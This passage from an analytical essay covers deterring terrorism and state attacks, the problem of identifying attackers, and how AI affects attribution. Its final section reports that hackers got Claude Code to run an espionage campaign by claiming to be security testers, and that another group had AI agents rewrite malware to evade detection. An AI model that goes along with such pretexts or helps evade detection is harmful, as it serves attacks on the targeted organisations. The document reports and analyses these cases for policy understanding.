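Their test case is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which fought for Muslim self-rule in the southern Philippines. The MILF had opened its camps to fighters from al-Qaeda and from Jemaah Islamiah, a militant network in Southeast Asia. The Philippine army overran the group's main base in 2000, but the MILF kept fighting. After September 11, Washington and Manila threatened to add it to the American list of terrorist organisations, which would have restricted its fundraising abroad. The US ambassador also warned that the MILF's region would lose $30 million in aid unless the group cut its links to Jemaah Islamiah. Manila kept negotiating over self-rule, so the group had something to gain from restraint. In November 2002 the MILF promised to help the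 authorities arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaeda and Jemaah Islamiah. It later gave the army intelligence for strikes on other armed groups.

Trager and Zagorcheva contrast this with the use of force against Abu Sayyaf, a smaller group in the same region. In 2002 about 1,300 American and more than 3,000 Philippine troops took part in an operation that killed several hundred Abu Sayyaf members. Most of the group's leaders survived, moved to another island and organised more bombings.

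The comparison is imperfect. Abu Sayyaf seems to have wanted ransom money more than a political settlement, so it might have behaved differently from the MILF even under the same treatment. The MILF's peace talks had also begun before September 11. Later events give the argument some support, since the MILF signed a peace agreement in 2014 and its leaders later ran a regional government. But in January 2015, 44 police commandos died during a raid on a Jemaah Islamiah bomb-maker who was living near MILF communities, and MILF fighters were among those who fought them. It is unclear how hard the MILF had tried to keep such people out.

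### What followed punishment in Israel and Northern Ireland

Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015), in *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, compared districts over time to study Israel's demolition of Palestinian houses during the second intifada, the uprising that began in 2000. Israel destroyed some houses to punish the families of suicide bombers and other operatives, and others only because of their location. An increase of one standard deviation in punitive demolitions led to about 12% fewer suicide attackers from an average district, while the same increase in location-based demolitions led to about 49% more.

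This suggests that some people who were ready to die still cared what happened to their families, and that punishment works only when people can avoid it by refraining, as Schelling's requirement of assurance implies. A family that loses its house because of its location gains nothing from restraint. The effect of punishment was modest and faded with time and distance. It also came from punishing relatives who may have done nothing, and problems of this kind are why *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values* argues that the policies needed to deter terrorists conflict with American values.

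Dugan and Chenoweth (2012), in *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, looked at a much wider range of Israeli policy. They used news reports to rate the government's actions towards Palestinians between 1987 and 2004 on a scale from conciliatory to repressive, and compared them with later terrorist attacks. Repressive actions either had no relation to the number of attacks or preceded an increase. Conciliatory actions generally preceded a decrease, though the pattern varied between periods. Governments may be more conciliatory when they already expect calm, so the conciliatory actions may not have caused all of that decrease.

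In *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland*, LaFree, Dugan and Korte (2009) estimated how the risk of a new attack changed after each of six British measures between 1969 and 1992. Overall, they found more evidence of backlash than of deterrence. Only Operation Motorman, in which thousands of troops retook areas under paramilitary control in July 1972, was followed by a significant fall in risk. Motorman was at least partly denial, because it took away ground where the Irish Republican Army (IRA) had operated freely.

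The three studies measure different things, but together they count against broad repression. The best evidence for punishment comes from the narrowest measure, where the effect was still small.

### From suicide bombs to mass-casualty weapons

These results may not carry over to mass-casualty weapons. A policy that prevents 12% of suicide bombings saves many lives, but one that lowers the chance of an engineered pandemic by 12% leaves most of the danger. Israel could demolish a bomber's house because it knew his name and its army could reach his town, but someone who releases a pathogen may never be identified. Attacks with such weapons have also been too rare for researchers to learn what deters them by comparing districts and months.

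Davis and Jenkins feared that al-Qaeda might expect to use weapons of mass destruction without suffering anything comparable in return. The United States would not answer with chemical or biological weapons, nuclear weapons would rarely be suitable, and the terrorists would offer few good targets. Davis and Jenkins therefore proposed threatening any state or group that even tolerated terrorists seeking such weapons, and acting on weaker evidence than usual.

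In other ways, mass-casualty attacks may be easier to deter than bombings. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that a group will limit its violence if small attacks serve its aims without provoking a devastating response. They cite a count in which the United States retaliated with military force only three times for 2,400 terrorist incidents directed against it between 1983 and 1998. A group could reasonably expect to survive the response to one more bombing, but not the response to killing a million people. After an attack that large, it might also lose the supporters who hide and fund it. So an organisation that regularly bombs buses could still decide against using a pathogen.

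Davis and Jenkins also suggested publicising the risk that a disease released in America would spread to the Middle East and kill huge numbers of people there. They admitted that the idea was controversial, even among their colleagues. Its advantage is that the disease could spread whether or not anyone identifies the attacker. But the warning can only deter people who care about the populations at risk, so it would not deter an apocalyptic cult. The groups that still want such a weapon after considering all this are likely to be the hardest to deter.

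### Groups that govern territory

A group that wins territory gains buildings, revenue and a population that expects it to govern, all of which its enemies can threaten. The case of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement and political party, shows that such threats can deter a group but easily fail.

In 1996 Israel bombarded southern Lebanon, and about 400,000 people fled. The bombardment did not stop Hezbollah's rockets, but an agreement followed in which Hezbollah promised not to attack targets inside Israel and Israel promised not to attack Lebanese civilians. Trager and Zagorcheva wrote in 2005 that this agreement had generally contained the conflict. In July 2006 Hezbollah captured two Israeli soldiers in a cross-border raid, which started a 34-day war. Its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, later said he would not have ordered the raid if he had known what it would lead to. In 2008 Major General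 Gadi Eisenkot, who led Israel's Northern Command, threatened to destroy any Lebanese village used to fire on Israel. When Israel attacked Hamas in Gaza a few months later, only about half a dozen rockets came from Lebanon. Hezbollah had apparently learned from the 2006 war how severe Israel's retaliation could be.

Kirchofer (2017), in *Managing Non-State Threats with Cumulative Deterrence-by-Denial*, credited Israel with "relative success" in deterring hostile states and armed groups through repeated military action. On 7 October 2023 Hamas, which had governed Gaza since 2007, led an attack that killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. JINSA, an American institute that advocates close military ties with Israel, argued afterwards that Israel's deterrence of Hamas had collapsed. It noted that recent operations against another Gaza group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad,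 had not reduced Hamas's willingness to fight.

Hamas had largely stayed out of those earlier fights, and many Israeli officials took this as a sign that it was deterred. In hindsight it looks more like the temporary restraint that Trager and Zagorcheva describe, in which a group waits while it prepares a larger attack. Hamas may have underestimated Israel's response, or expected Hezbollah and Iran to join in with full force. It may also have valued its cause more than its rule over Gaza and the lives of the people there. Whatever the reason, Israel could threaten the territory Hamas governed, but this was not enough to deter Hamas's leaders. Denial also failed, because the attackers broke through a border fence equipped with sensors and remotely operated guns.

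The Houthis, who control much of north-western Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea in November 2023 and continued despite American and British air strikes. In May 2025, after weeks of heavier bombing, they agreed to stop attacking American ships. The bombing may have secured that agreement, but the Houthis kept firing at Israel and sank two merchant ships that July.

The Taliban lost power in 2001 after refusing to hand over bin Laden, and they had every reason to remember that when they regained it in 2021. Yet in 2022 an American drone killed bin Laden's successor, Ayman al-Zawahiri, at a house in Kabul. Letting him live there was a serious risk for the Taliban, but a much smaller one than letting him organise another attack like September 11.

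### Why denial carries the burden

The threat of punishment has the least effect on people who want a catastrophe, who intend to die and have nothing else they want to protect, or who are confident that nobody will identify them. If a group is committed enough and its aims are unacceptable enough, the state may also have nothing to offer in return for restraint. Terrorists like these may be a small share of the total, but even one with a mass-casualty weapon could cause a catastrophe.

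Denial by defences can still deter terrorists, because an attacker who would accept any punishment may see no point in a plan that will fail. If he tries anyway, the same defences may stop him, whereas a threat of retaliation has already failed by the time an attack begins.

Matthew Kroenig and Barry Pavel, who had worked on counterterrorism at the Pentagon, helped bring this thinking into policy. A book cited in the Atlantic Council's *Deterrence for the post-9/11 era* credits them with a role in the first US government-wide strategy for deterring terrorist networks. Their *How to Deter Terrorism* (2012) distinguishes tactical denial, which makes an attack likely to fail, from strategic denial, which keeps a successful attack from achieving what the group wanted. Stronger cockpit doors are an example of tactical denial, and a public that carries on as normal after a bombing is an example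 of strategic denial. But carrying on as normal would help little in a pandemic, and it is no obstacle to someone whose aim is simply to kill.

In *Deterring Rational Fanatics*, the political scientist Alex Wilner says deterrence is "not a panacea" for terrorism but can guide how states respond. Besides punishment and denial, he includes delegitimisation, which means attacking the political or religious beliefs used to justify the violence. In 2007, for example, the Egyptian jihadist thinker Sayyid Imam al-Sharif renounced much of the violence his earlier writings had helped to justify. Al-Zawahiri thought this damaging enough to write a book-length reply. Delegitimisation is most useful against groups that depend on an audience, and would probably have less effect on a lone attacker who has worked out his own reasons.

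Denial has a mixed record too. During the second intifada, Israel put guards at restaurants and bus stations and built barriers and checkpoints. By 2004 bombers had fewer easy targets, and some blew themselves up without getting into the place they meant to attack. Suicide bombings declined, although arrests and killings of militants probably contributed. But in 2006 al-Qaeda plotted to destroy transatlantic airliners with liquid explosives, even though aircraft were among the best-protected civilian targets. A group may value a famous or difficult target more, which can offset the lower chance of success.

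Davis and Jenkins point out that the pattern of a defence's failures matters as well as their number. An attacker can't plan around random failures and may be deterred even when his odds are fairly good, but he can exploit a defence that always fails in the same place. Strict safeguards on one AI model, for instance, will not discourage someone who can download a similarly capable model without them.

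## Identifying an attacker: past records and formal models

In the deterrence condition, the chance that a victim identifies its attacker is a single number, *a*. In practice, an investigation has to answer up to three questions: which machine, weapon or material caused the damage, which person or group used it, and which government, if any, ordered or supported the attack.

A claim of responsibility, or even an arrest, may not show whether a state was behind an attack. In 2012 attackers disrupted the websites of several of America's largest banks, and a group called the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters claimed responsibility. According to *Act and Actor Attribution in Cyberspace* (2014), researchers disagreed about whether the group had done it, while Senator Joe Lieberman said Iran had done it in response to US sanctions. Rid and Buchanan (2014) mention an older case in *Attributing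 Cyber Attacks*. The police caught Gavrilo Princip as soon as he had shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, but his arrest didn't show Austria whether he was an agent of the Serbian state.

Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, points out that what a decision-maker needs to identify depends on what they want to do. A network administrator who wants to block an intruder may need to identify only the machine. A prosecutor needs to identify a person, and a president who wants to punish a state needs to identify a government. Lin adds that naming the party ultimately responsible is partly a legal and political matter. Even with all the facts, someone has to decide how much support for an attack makes a government responsible for it.

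The proof required also varies. A criminal court convicts a named person only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the defence can challenge the evidence. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, requires "fully conclusive" evidence when one state accuses another of something exceptionally grave. A government making a public accusation sets its own standard and may keep much of its evidence secret to protect informants and intercepts. When American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, they needed only probable cause for the indictment. China was unlikely to hand the officers over, so the evidence would probably never come before a jury.

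Military retaliation has no agreed standard of proof. *The Attribution Problem and Cyber Armed Attacks* (Finlay and Payne) explains that a state is legally responsible only for acts attributable to it, but no treaty says how certain the victim must be before it strikes back. Leaders decide on the evidence they have, sometimes within days, so they may bomb another country on weaker proof than a criminal conviction requires.

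### How often investigators identify terrorists

The best-known attempt to measure attribution is *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. They asked whether a government could give terrorists a nuclear bomb, let them use it and escape retaliation. They reasoned that a leader who didn't fear retaliation would launch the attack himself, so handing over the bomb makes sense only for a leader who fears retaliation and expects to stay hidden.

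No terrorist has detonated a nuclear weapon, so Lieber and Press looked at conventional attacks. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's afraid of nuclear terrorism?* (2013) reports that their dataset covered more than 18,000 attacks worldwide between 1998 and 2008. The records came from the Global Terrorism Database, which lists each attack's perpetrator if one has been identified.

| Attacks | Share with an identified perpetrator |
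|---|---|
| All attacks | 40–45% |
| 0–4 deaths | 40% |
| 100 or more deaths | 73% |
| 10 or more deaths, in the United States or a major ally | 97% |

The figures for the smallest attacks come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013), and the overall rate comes from a review by the nuclear strategy scholar Christine Leah. Lieber and Press explain the pattern by arguing that the more people an attack kills, the harder the victim tries to find out who did it.

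The 97% rate covers any attack with at least ten deaths, though people often quote it as if it described only the deadliest attacks. It is higher than the 73% rate because of where the attacks happened. The United States and its allies have large intelligence services and share what they learn, whereas many of the countries that suffer the most terrorism have much less intelligence capacity. The 97% rate also rests on few cases. In *The Sham of All Fears*, Lieber and Press give the count as 36 of 37. Treating those attacks as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval from about 86% to nearly 100%, which is still high.

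These rates concern only the group that carried out the attack. Lieber and Press have no success rate for tracing the group to its sponsor, and rely instead on the argument that there would be few suspects. They count six states that sponsor terrorist groups, and most of the groups have only one or two sponsors. Of the six, only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. They also argue that a leader would give a bomb only to a group that he had trusted for years and that had shown it could keep secrets and carry out complicated operations, and that investigators would already associate such a group with him. *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, their policy brief for the Belfer Center, says that Pakistan would hardly stake its future on Hezbollah, or Iran on the Pakistani group Lashkar-e-Taiba.

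The argument is persuasive for the suspects of 2013, but the set of suspects can change. The United States put North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, back on its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2017. The probabilities of success at the two steps multiply, so the less reliable step matters most. If investigators identify the group 97% of the time and then its sponsor 80% of the time, *a* for the sponsor is about 0.78.

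The policy brief also argues that American officials damage deterrence when they lament the gaps in nuclear forensics, which matches the material in a bomb to the reactor or enrichment plant that made it. In past attacks, investigators identified the culprits mostly through intercepted phone calls, computer surveillance, informants and tips from allies. The Wilson Quarterly adds that governments under suspicion have a reason to help. After September 11, Iran and Pakistan gave the United States intelligence.

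### Accidents, thieves and rogue insiders

Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, finds the argument convincing overall but notes that it assumes the material came from a state. The material could instead come from an individual such as A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Investigators might then trace it to Pakistan without learning whether anyone in the government had approved the sale.

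The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls it far-fetched that a government would deliberately give terrorists a nuclear weapon. It is more worried that terrorists will steal highly enriched uranium and build a crude bomb themselves. The world had about 1.39 million kilograms of this uranium in 2013, and the Center thought security was poor in Russia and Pakistan. Deterring governments from giving weapons away reduces this danger only if it also makes them guard their stocks better.

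Lieber and Press considered theft mainly as an excuse. They argue that a hostile leader who claimed that terrorists had stolen his bomb would not get the benefit of the doubt. When a reader of their article asked whether Iran could blame a rogue commander, Press replied that an adviser who proposed this plan to the Supreme Leader would probably be hanged.

Retaliating even when a government claims theft is a good answer to false claims, but it also punishes a government that really was robbed and gave nothing away. This raises *q*, the chance of punishment despite restraint, in the deterrence condition. The threat may still be useful if it frightens governments into locking up their uranium. The United States has said since 2006 that it would hold any state that helps terrorists get nuclear weapons "fully accountable", but the Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* describes applying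 this to a merely negligent state as highly contentious.

### Whether bombings are a fair sample

The record of conventional bombings may even understate the chance of attributing a nuclear attack. The blast would destroy evidence, but few places could have supplied the bomb, and the victim would spend almost anything to find the culprit. The record is a much less reliable guide for attacks with pathogens or software.

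START, the research consortium that runs the database, describes its sources in the *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2016) as public and unclassified, such as news reports. The database can therefore miss a culprit known only to the intelligence services, or record an innocent party as the culprit. It also contains little information about how long attribution took, which matters to a government under pressure to respond. After bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people in March 2004, the Spanish government blamed the Basque separatist group ETA, but within days the evidence pointed to jihadists.

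Many terrorists also want people to know what they did. A group that claims its attack is much easier to identify, whereas a state that attacks in secret will choose people who keep quiet. Press suggests that claims are not essential, because the United States had firmly identified al-Qaeda as responsible for September 11 well before the group admitted it. But al-Qaeda was already a prime suspect, and the 19 hijackers had left behind tickets, bank records and flight-school registrations.

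Pathogens can be much harder to trace than bombs. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, too few for the attack to count towards the 97%. Despite the enormous resources behind its investigation, the FBI spent years pursuing the wrong scientist before it named another, Bruce Ivins, in 2008. Ivins had already killed himself, so no court tested the case, and a National Research Council panel later concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

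Lieber and Press's explanation for the link between deaths and attribution could also be incomplete. Until now, killing a hundred people has usually taken an organisation with recruits, money and a history, and such organisations are easier to identify than a few unknown individuals. If that partly explains the link, the link will weaken once AI lets a few unknown individuals do as much damage. Investigators would still try hard, but they would have fewer phone calls to intercept and fewer informants to ask.

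### Tracing cyberattacks

Around 2010, many people thought that hackers could attack with almost no risk of being identified. William Lynn, then the US deputy secretary of defense, wrote that a missile comes with a return address and a computer virus generally does not. Rid and Buchanan objected that this view treats attribution as a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or don't. They described it as a process of gradually reducing uncertainty, in which political leaders decide how much effort to make.

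Attributing a cyber intrusion involves three levels of work. Technical staff find out how the intruders got in. Analysts combine those findings with other intelligence to work out what kind of operation it was and what kind of attacker could have run it. Senior officials judge who was responsible and why. Certainty tends to fall from one level to the next, because computer code can show how an intrusion worked but rarely shows the motive.

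Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into American military and research networks that came to light in 1998, shows why the other intelligence matters. The hackers took data ranging from helmet designs to atmospheric measurements, and at first the FBI was overwhelmed. Investigators then drew on intercepted communications and human sources, and used old aerial images of suspect buildings to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. They eventually attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable confidence. Private companies seldom have such sources, which is one reason Rid and Buchanan think states with strong intelligence agencies are better at attribution.

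Other hackers gave themselves away through ordinary habits. The Chinese officers whom prosecutors charged in 2014 had set their servers to pause at lunchtime, at night and at weekends, which matched office hours in Shanghai. In another case, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike linked the online name "cpyy" to Chen Ping, whose photo album showed military hats and a building that turned out to be the headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Some other security companies are more sceptical about tracing individuals this way. A careful attacker can also plant such clues or avoid leaving them.

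Bias can also mislead investigators. Rid and Buchanan imagine that Saudi officials trace an attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco to a few Shia activists in their own country. Officials who already distrust Shia citizens might assume that Iran gave the orders, even without evidence of a link.

Rid and Buchanan also note that how much anyone spends on tracing an intrusion often depends on the damage it does. A company may ignore a breach that seems to have done no harm. Lindsay, in *Tipping the Scales*, bases a theory of deterrence on this difference in spending. Hackers attack low-value targets anonymously all the time, but he argues that these attacks are poor evidence about high-value targets, whose defenders will spend far more to find and punish an attacker. Ambitious attackers also have to keep up a deception for longer and against better defenders, so they are more likely to be exposed.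 In his theory, deterrence works for high-value targets, where it matters most, but usually fails for others.

This agrees with what Lieber and Press found for bombings, and later cases give it some support. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. In February 2018 Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military. Egloff writes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at attribution and that much of the significant activity now has a known author. But the public accusation over NotPetya took eight months, and a leader may not have that long in a crisis.

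Attackers face uncertainty too. Lin points out that they can't be confident of staying hidden, because they don't know whether anyone has intercepted their conversations. An attacker who overrates the victim's intelligence services may therefore hold back from an attack that nobody could have traced.

### Why the number of suspects matters

Lieber and Press's argument relied heavily on the length of the suspect list, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose exactly one of several suspects carried out an attack, and the victim considers them equally likely before looking at the evidence. The evidence is 20 times as likely to turn up if state S is guilty as if any particular other suspect is.

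Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a belief on new evidence, gives S a weight of 20 and everyone else a weight of 1. The chance that S is guilty is S's weight divided by the total weight.

| Suspects | Calculation | Chance that S is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 / (20 + 2) | 91% |
| 7 | 20 / (20 + 6) | 77% |
| 21 | 20 / (20 + 20) | 50% |
| 50 | 20 / (20 + 49) | 29% |

With three suspects, many governments would feel sure enough to act. With fifty, S is still by far the most likely culprit, but a government that retaliated against it would have a 71% chance of hitting an innocent country. To get back to 91% confidence in S's guilt, investigators would need evidence that favoured S by 490 to 1.

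Now suppose three states, including S, have a dangerous AI system, and a developer then publishes a similar one, which 47 armed groups download. S has the same leaders, cities and wealth as before, and the investigators are just as skilled. But S is now harder to deter, because it knows its victim would have many more suspects. Spreading a capability to many non-state actors therefore adds the danger from those actors and also weakens the threat of retaliation that restrained the states.

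The effect depends on how plausible the new suspects are. If each of the 47 groups is only a tenth as likely as a state to have carried out the attack, together they add 4.7 to the total, and the chance that S is guilty is 20/26.7, or 75%. If each is a hundredth as likely, the chance is 89%. Thousands of people who download a model out of curiosity would make little difference if almost none of them wanted to attack anyone or had the skill. Investigators can also rule out whole classes of suspects if, for example, the attack needed a large laboratory or knowledge that only a military would have.

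This is a problem for anyone who judges recipients one at a time. It may be fairly safe for a hostile state to have a capability that only two other states have, but much less safe for it to have one that anybody can use.

### Several attackers and one defender

Suspects also respond to one another. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) presents a mathematical model of one defender facing several possible attackers. At most one of them gets a chance to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, which could include evidence such as the attackers' code and server locations, and chooses whom to punish, if anyone.

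The signal can mislead the defender in different ways. In a false alarm, it indicates an attack when nobody has attacked. Something like this happened in 2018, when the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent attempt to break into its voter database. The Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate a Russian attack. In a detection failure, the defender misses a real attack. Stuxnet, for example, made Iranian centrifuges malfunction for more than a year while Iran blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage. Stuxnet is also an exception to Lindsay's rule, because it was an ambitious attack on a highly valuable target.

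Misidentification means blaming the wrong attacker. In 1998, three teenagers in California and Israel stole data from American military networks as the United States prepared for possible military action against Iraq. The attacks seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and the Pentagon at first blamed Iraq and sent a strike team there.

The defender in the model wants to punish only the guilty. It gains *y*, a number between 0 and 1, from any retaliation, but loses 1 if the target is innocent. The net gain is therefore *y* against a guilty party and *y* − 1 against an innocent one. On average, the defender benefits from retaliating only if the probability of guilt is greater than 1 − *y*. If *y* is 0.25, the defender must be more than 75% sure.

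Each attacker compares its gain with how much attacking raises its chance of punishment. The chance that it would be punished anyway, because of a false alarm or someone else's attack, corresponds to *q* in the deterrence condition.

The main result is that one aggressive attacker makes the others bolder. In the earlier example with three suspects, the evidence made S 91% likely to be guilty. If another suspect, T, starts to attack so often that the defender considers it ten times as likely a culprit as before, the same evidence gives S a probability of guilt of 20/(20 + 10 + 1), about 65%. A defender who needs 75% will no longer retaliate, so S can attack more safely even though its disguise is no better.

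Baliga and colleagues see this pattern in false-flag operations, in which an attacker imitates someone else. American officials say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea's earlier hacking made it a believable culprit. Such cases show that attackers like to hide behind notorious ones, but they don't confirm the model's prediction that Russia would have attacked less if North Korea had been quieter.

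The model also predicts that attackers will prefer to imitate countries that are easy to identify, since signals pointing to them look especially convincing. The possibility of imitation can also protect these countries from retaliation. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* describes Titan Rain, a series of intrusions in the early 2000s in which hackers stole flight-planning software and plans for army helicopters. Investigators traced them to addresses in China, but the United States did not retaliate, partly because someone else might have been using Chinese computers.

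The attackers' growing boldness is limited because suspicion of each one depends on how often it attacks relative to the others. If all of them attacked twice as often, none would look less guilty than before. The model therefore settles at a single outcome.

In the model, a terrorist group that nobody can deter is dangerous even when it isn't the one attacking. Its gain from an attack always exceeds the punishment, so it strikes whenever it can and draws suspicion away from everyone else. States that would otherwise have been deterred can then attack with less risk of being blamed. Baliga and colleagues criticise the Pentagon's 2018 cyber strategy for concentrating on Russia and China. They argue that neglecting smaller attackers emboldens them, which gives Russia and China more cover.

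### When better attribution backfires

Some improvements always strengthen deterrence in the model. Fewer false alarms help, because each remaining alarm is then more likely to be real. Detecting more attacks also helps, provided that the defender can identify who carried out the additional ones. The defender is better off missing an attack than detecting it without being able to identify the attacker, because a detected attack of unknown origin leads to no punishment and makes the defender less sure of anyone's guilt in other cases.

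The same logic explains how better detection can do harm. Baliga and colleagues give an example, with invented numbers, in which Iran defends itself against Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of each country's attacks. An attack that looks Israeli is Israeli 76% of the time, and one that looks Saudi is always Saudi, so Iran retaliates after either kind. Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack, and Saudi Arabia takes half.

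Then Iran learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look like Saudi attacks. Iran can no longer be sure who is behind an attack that looks Saudi, so it stops retaliating after those. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking more. Some Saudi attacks look Israeli, so Iran's confidence that an Israeli-looking attack came from Israel also drops below 75%. In the end Iran retaliates against nobody, and both countries attack at every opportunity.

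Seeking certainty about who attacked can lead to more attacks, even with a single potential attacker. Suppose the United States discovers code that only North Korean hackers use, but can find it in only some of their attacks. Finding the code lets the United States retaliate with confidence, but when there is an alarm and it doesn't find the code, it has more reason than before to think the alarm is false, so it retaliates less often. In the numerical example, North Korea's chance of attacking rises from one in four to one in three.

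These results depend on attackers knowing roughly what the defender can detect. A defender who improves detection in secret can only gain. The model also assumes that retaliation is worthwhile once the culprit is known, which leaves out Snyder's doubts about credibility. A government afraid of escalation would retaliate less than the model predicts.

Baliga and colleagues find that a defender that can commit itself in advance, for instance through a published military doctrine, should usually promise to retaliate more readily than it would want to after an attack. After some ambiguous signals, however, it should promise to retaliate less readily, because a firm policy deters real attackers and so false alarms make up a larger share of the remaining signals. It should also direct the extra threats at the adversaries most likely to be deterred by them, who may not be the most aggressive ones.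 In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky advise the American government to retaliate hard when its evidence is good and to accept that it can't deter every cyberattack.

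## How AI changes the identification of attackers

Investigators often identify hackers by their habits, such as reusing old code or working office hours. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that AI will hide many of these habits, and that more people will risk an attack as a result. This is a forecast, and they don't measure how often investigators identified attackers before and after attackers had AI. Several AI-assisted operations that came to light in 2025 and 2026 allow a first check of the forecast.

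### The traditional clues

Reused code has helped investigators identify attackers because the same groups attack repeatedly and seldom write everything from scratch. In 2018 American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over WannaCry, a program that had locked hundreds of thousands of computers the year before and demanded ransoms. Part of their case was code that WannaCry shared with earlier North Korean malware. Murphy and Stone expect AI to write new attack programs, which would leave investigators less reused code to match. An espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 has already gone some way towards this. It had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware and rewrite it if they did, according to the company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

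Clumsy language used to give away many phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious file or entering a password. Language models can write fluently in an attacker's second language, so this clue is probably disappearing fastest.

An attacker's working hours can reveal their time zone. Murphy and Stone point out that an AI agent can work around the clock, but if a person has to approve each important step, the agent's pauses still show when that person is at work.

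The servers, domain names and accounts behind an attack can link it to earlier ones. GTG-20006 automated much of the work of acquiring new ones, which makes the old ones easier to abandon. But attackers who use AI can still make careless mistakes. One French-speaking criminal in Anthropic's report used ten rented cloud machines to search phone apps for passwords and access keys, but exposed the address of one of the machines.

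AI weakens motive as evidence in a different way, by increasing the number of groups that could have carried out an attack. When a sophisticated operation needed a large team of specialists, investigators could assume that a state was behind it and ask which state would gain. Murphy and Stone argue that this reasoning becomes less useful once non-state actors can mount similar attacks. Anthropic says that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is responsible. It describes a political activist with stolen access keys, several criminals and a state spy, who each ran campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

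Motive still helps identify attackers when their targets are unusual. GTG-20006 targeted Ukrainian officials, embassies and makers of drone parts, and few governments other than Russia's would have reason to target all three. Anthropic linked the group to Russian state espionage based on these targets, its methods and its Russian-speaking operator.

### What the developer can see

When a hacker uses a commercial model, the developer's usage records give investigators a new source of evidence. The victim's network shows what the hacker did there, while the developer's records may also show what the hacker asked the model for, what went wrong and which other organisations were targets.

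Anthropic discovered such a case in mid-September 2025. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), hackers used its programming tool Claude Code against roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them. They had told the model that it was helping a security firm test its defences. Over ten days, Anthropic traced the extent of the operation, closed the hackers' accounts and notified affected organisations. It counted thousands of requests, often several per second, and estimated that the model had done 80–90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the theft of data.

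Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and said "with high confidence" that it was Chinese and state-sponsored. In its full report, Anthropic stated the Chinese link as fact without explaining how it knew. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, gave some of the reasons in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also worked roughly from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Working hours were still a clue, as in older attacks, even though the model did most of the work, because people had to choose the targets and check the results.

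Outsiders could verify very little of this. Security companies usually publish indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, so that others can look for signs of the same attack. In the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, the computer scientist Toby Murray said these were the most important details missing from Anthropic's account. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* complained that the account lacked even an "attribution hint". Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs, but he would not disclose all of its evidence about China.

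Anthropic could also see only the part of the operation that went through Claude. Its announcement first said that the model made thousands of requests per second, which it had to correct the next day. Without the logs, nobody outside the company could check the original figure or the corrected one.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop it was odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely monitored American model when they had private ones. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, perhaps to send Washington a message. A group that wanted China to be blamed would also have had reason to be seen. No public evidence points to such a group, though there is little to rule one out.

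An AI developer's usage records can link an attack to an innocent customer. Anthropic's 2026 report describes criminals who stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The developer's records would have tied those requests to the company that owned the key.

### Models on the attacker's own machines

An attacker can avoid appearing in the developer's records by running an open-weight model on its own computers. In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians reported that Kimsuky, a hacking group that works for North Korean intelligence, was preparing to do this. Genians found traces of three programs for running language models locally (Ollama, GPT4All and Msty) on servers the group used to control its malware. It also found a database that let a model search the group's documents.

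Genians found no sign that the hackers had trained their own model, and judged that they were still learning how to build AI into their attack tools. Some news coverage went further. The Next Web's *North Korea’s hackers are building their own AI tools* describes a group already automating its attacks with these tools, though it adds that Genians' findings could not be independently verified.

Genians still linked the activity to North Korea, mostly through traditional clues. The group disguised some files the same way as in a campaign that investigators had attributed to Kimsuky in 2024. The servers also held logs of an operator's typing. The operator spelled the Korean words for "history" and "exposed" with an initial *r*, as North Koreans do but South Koreans don't, and kept these spellings even after correcting the text.

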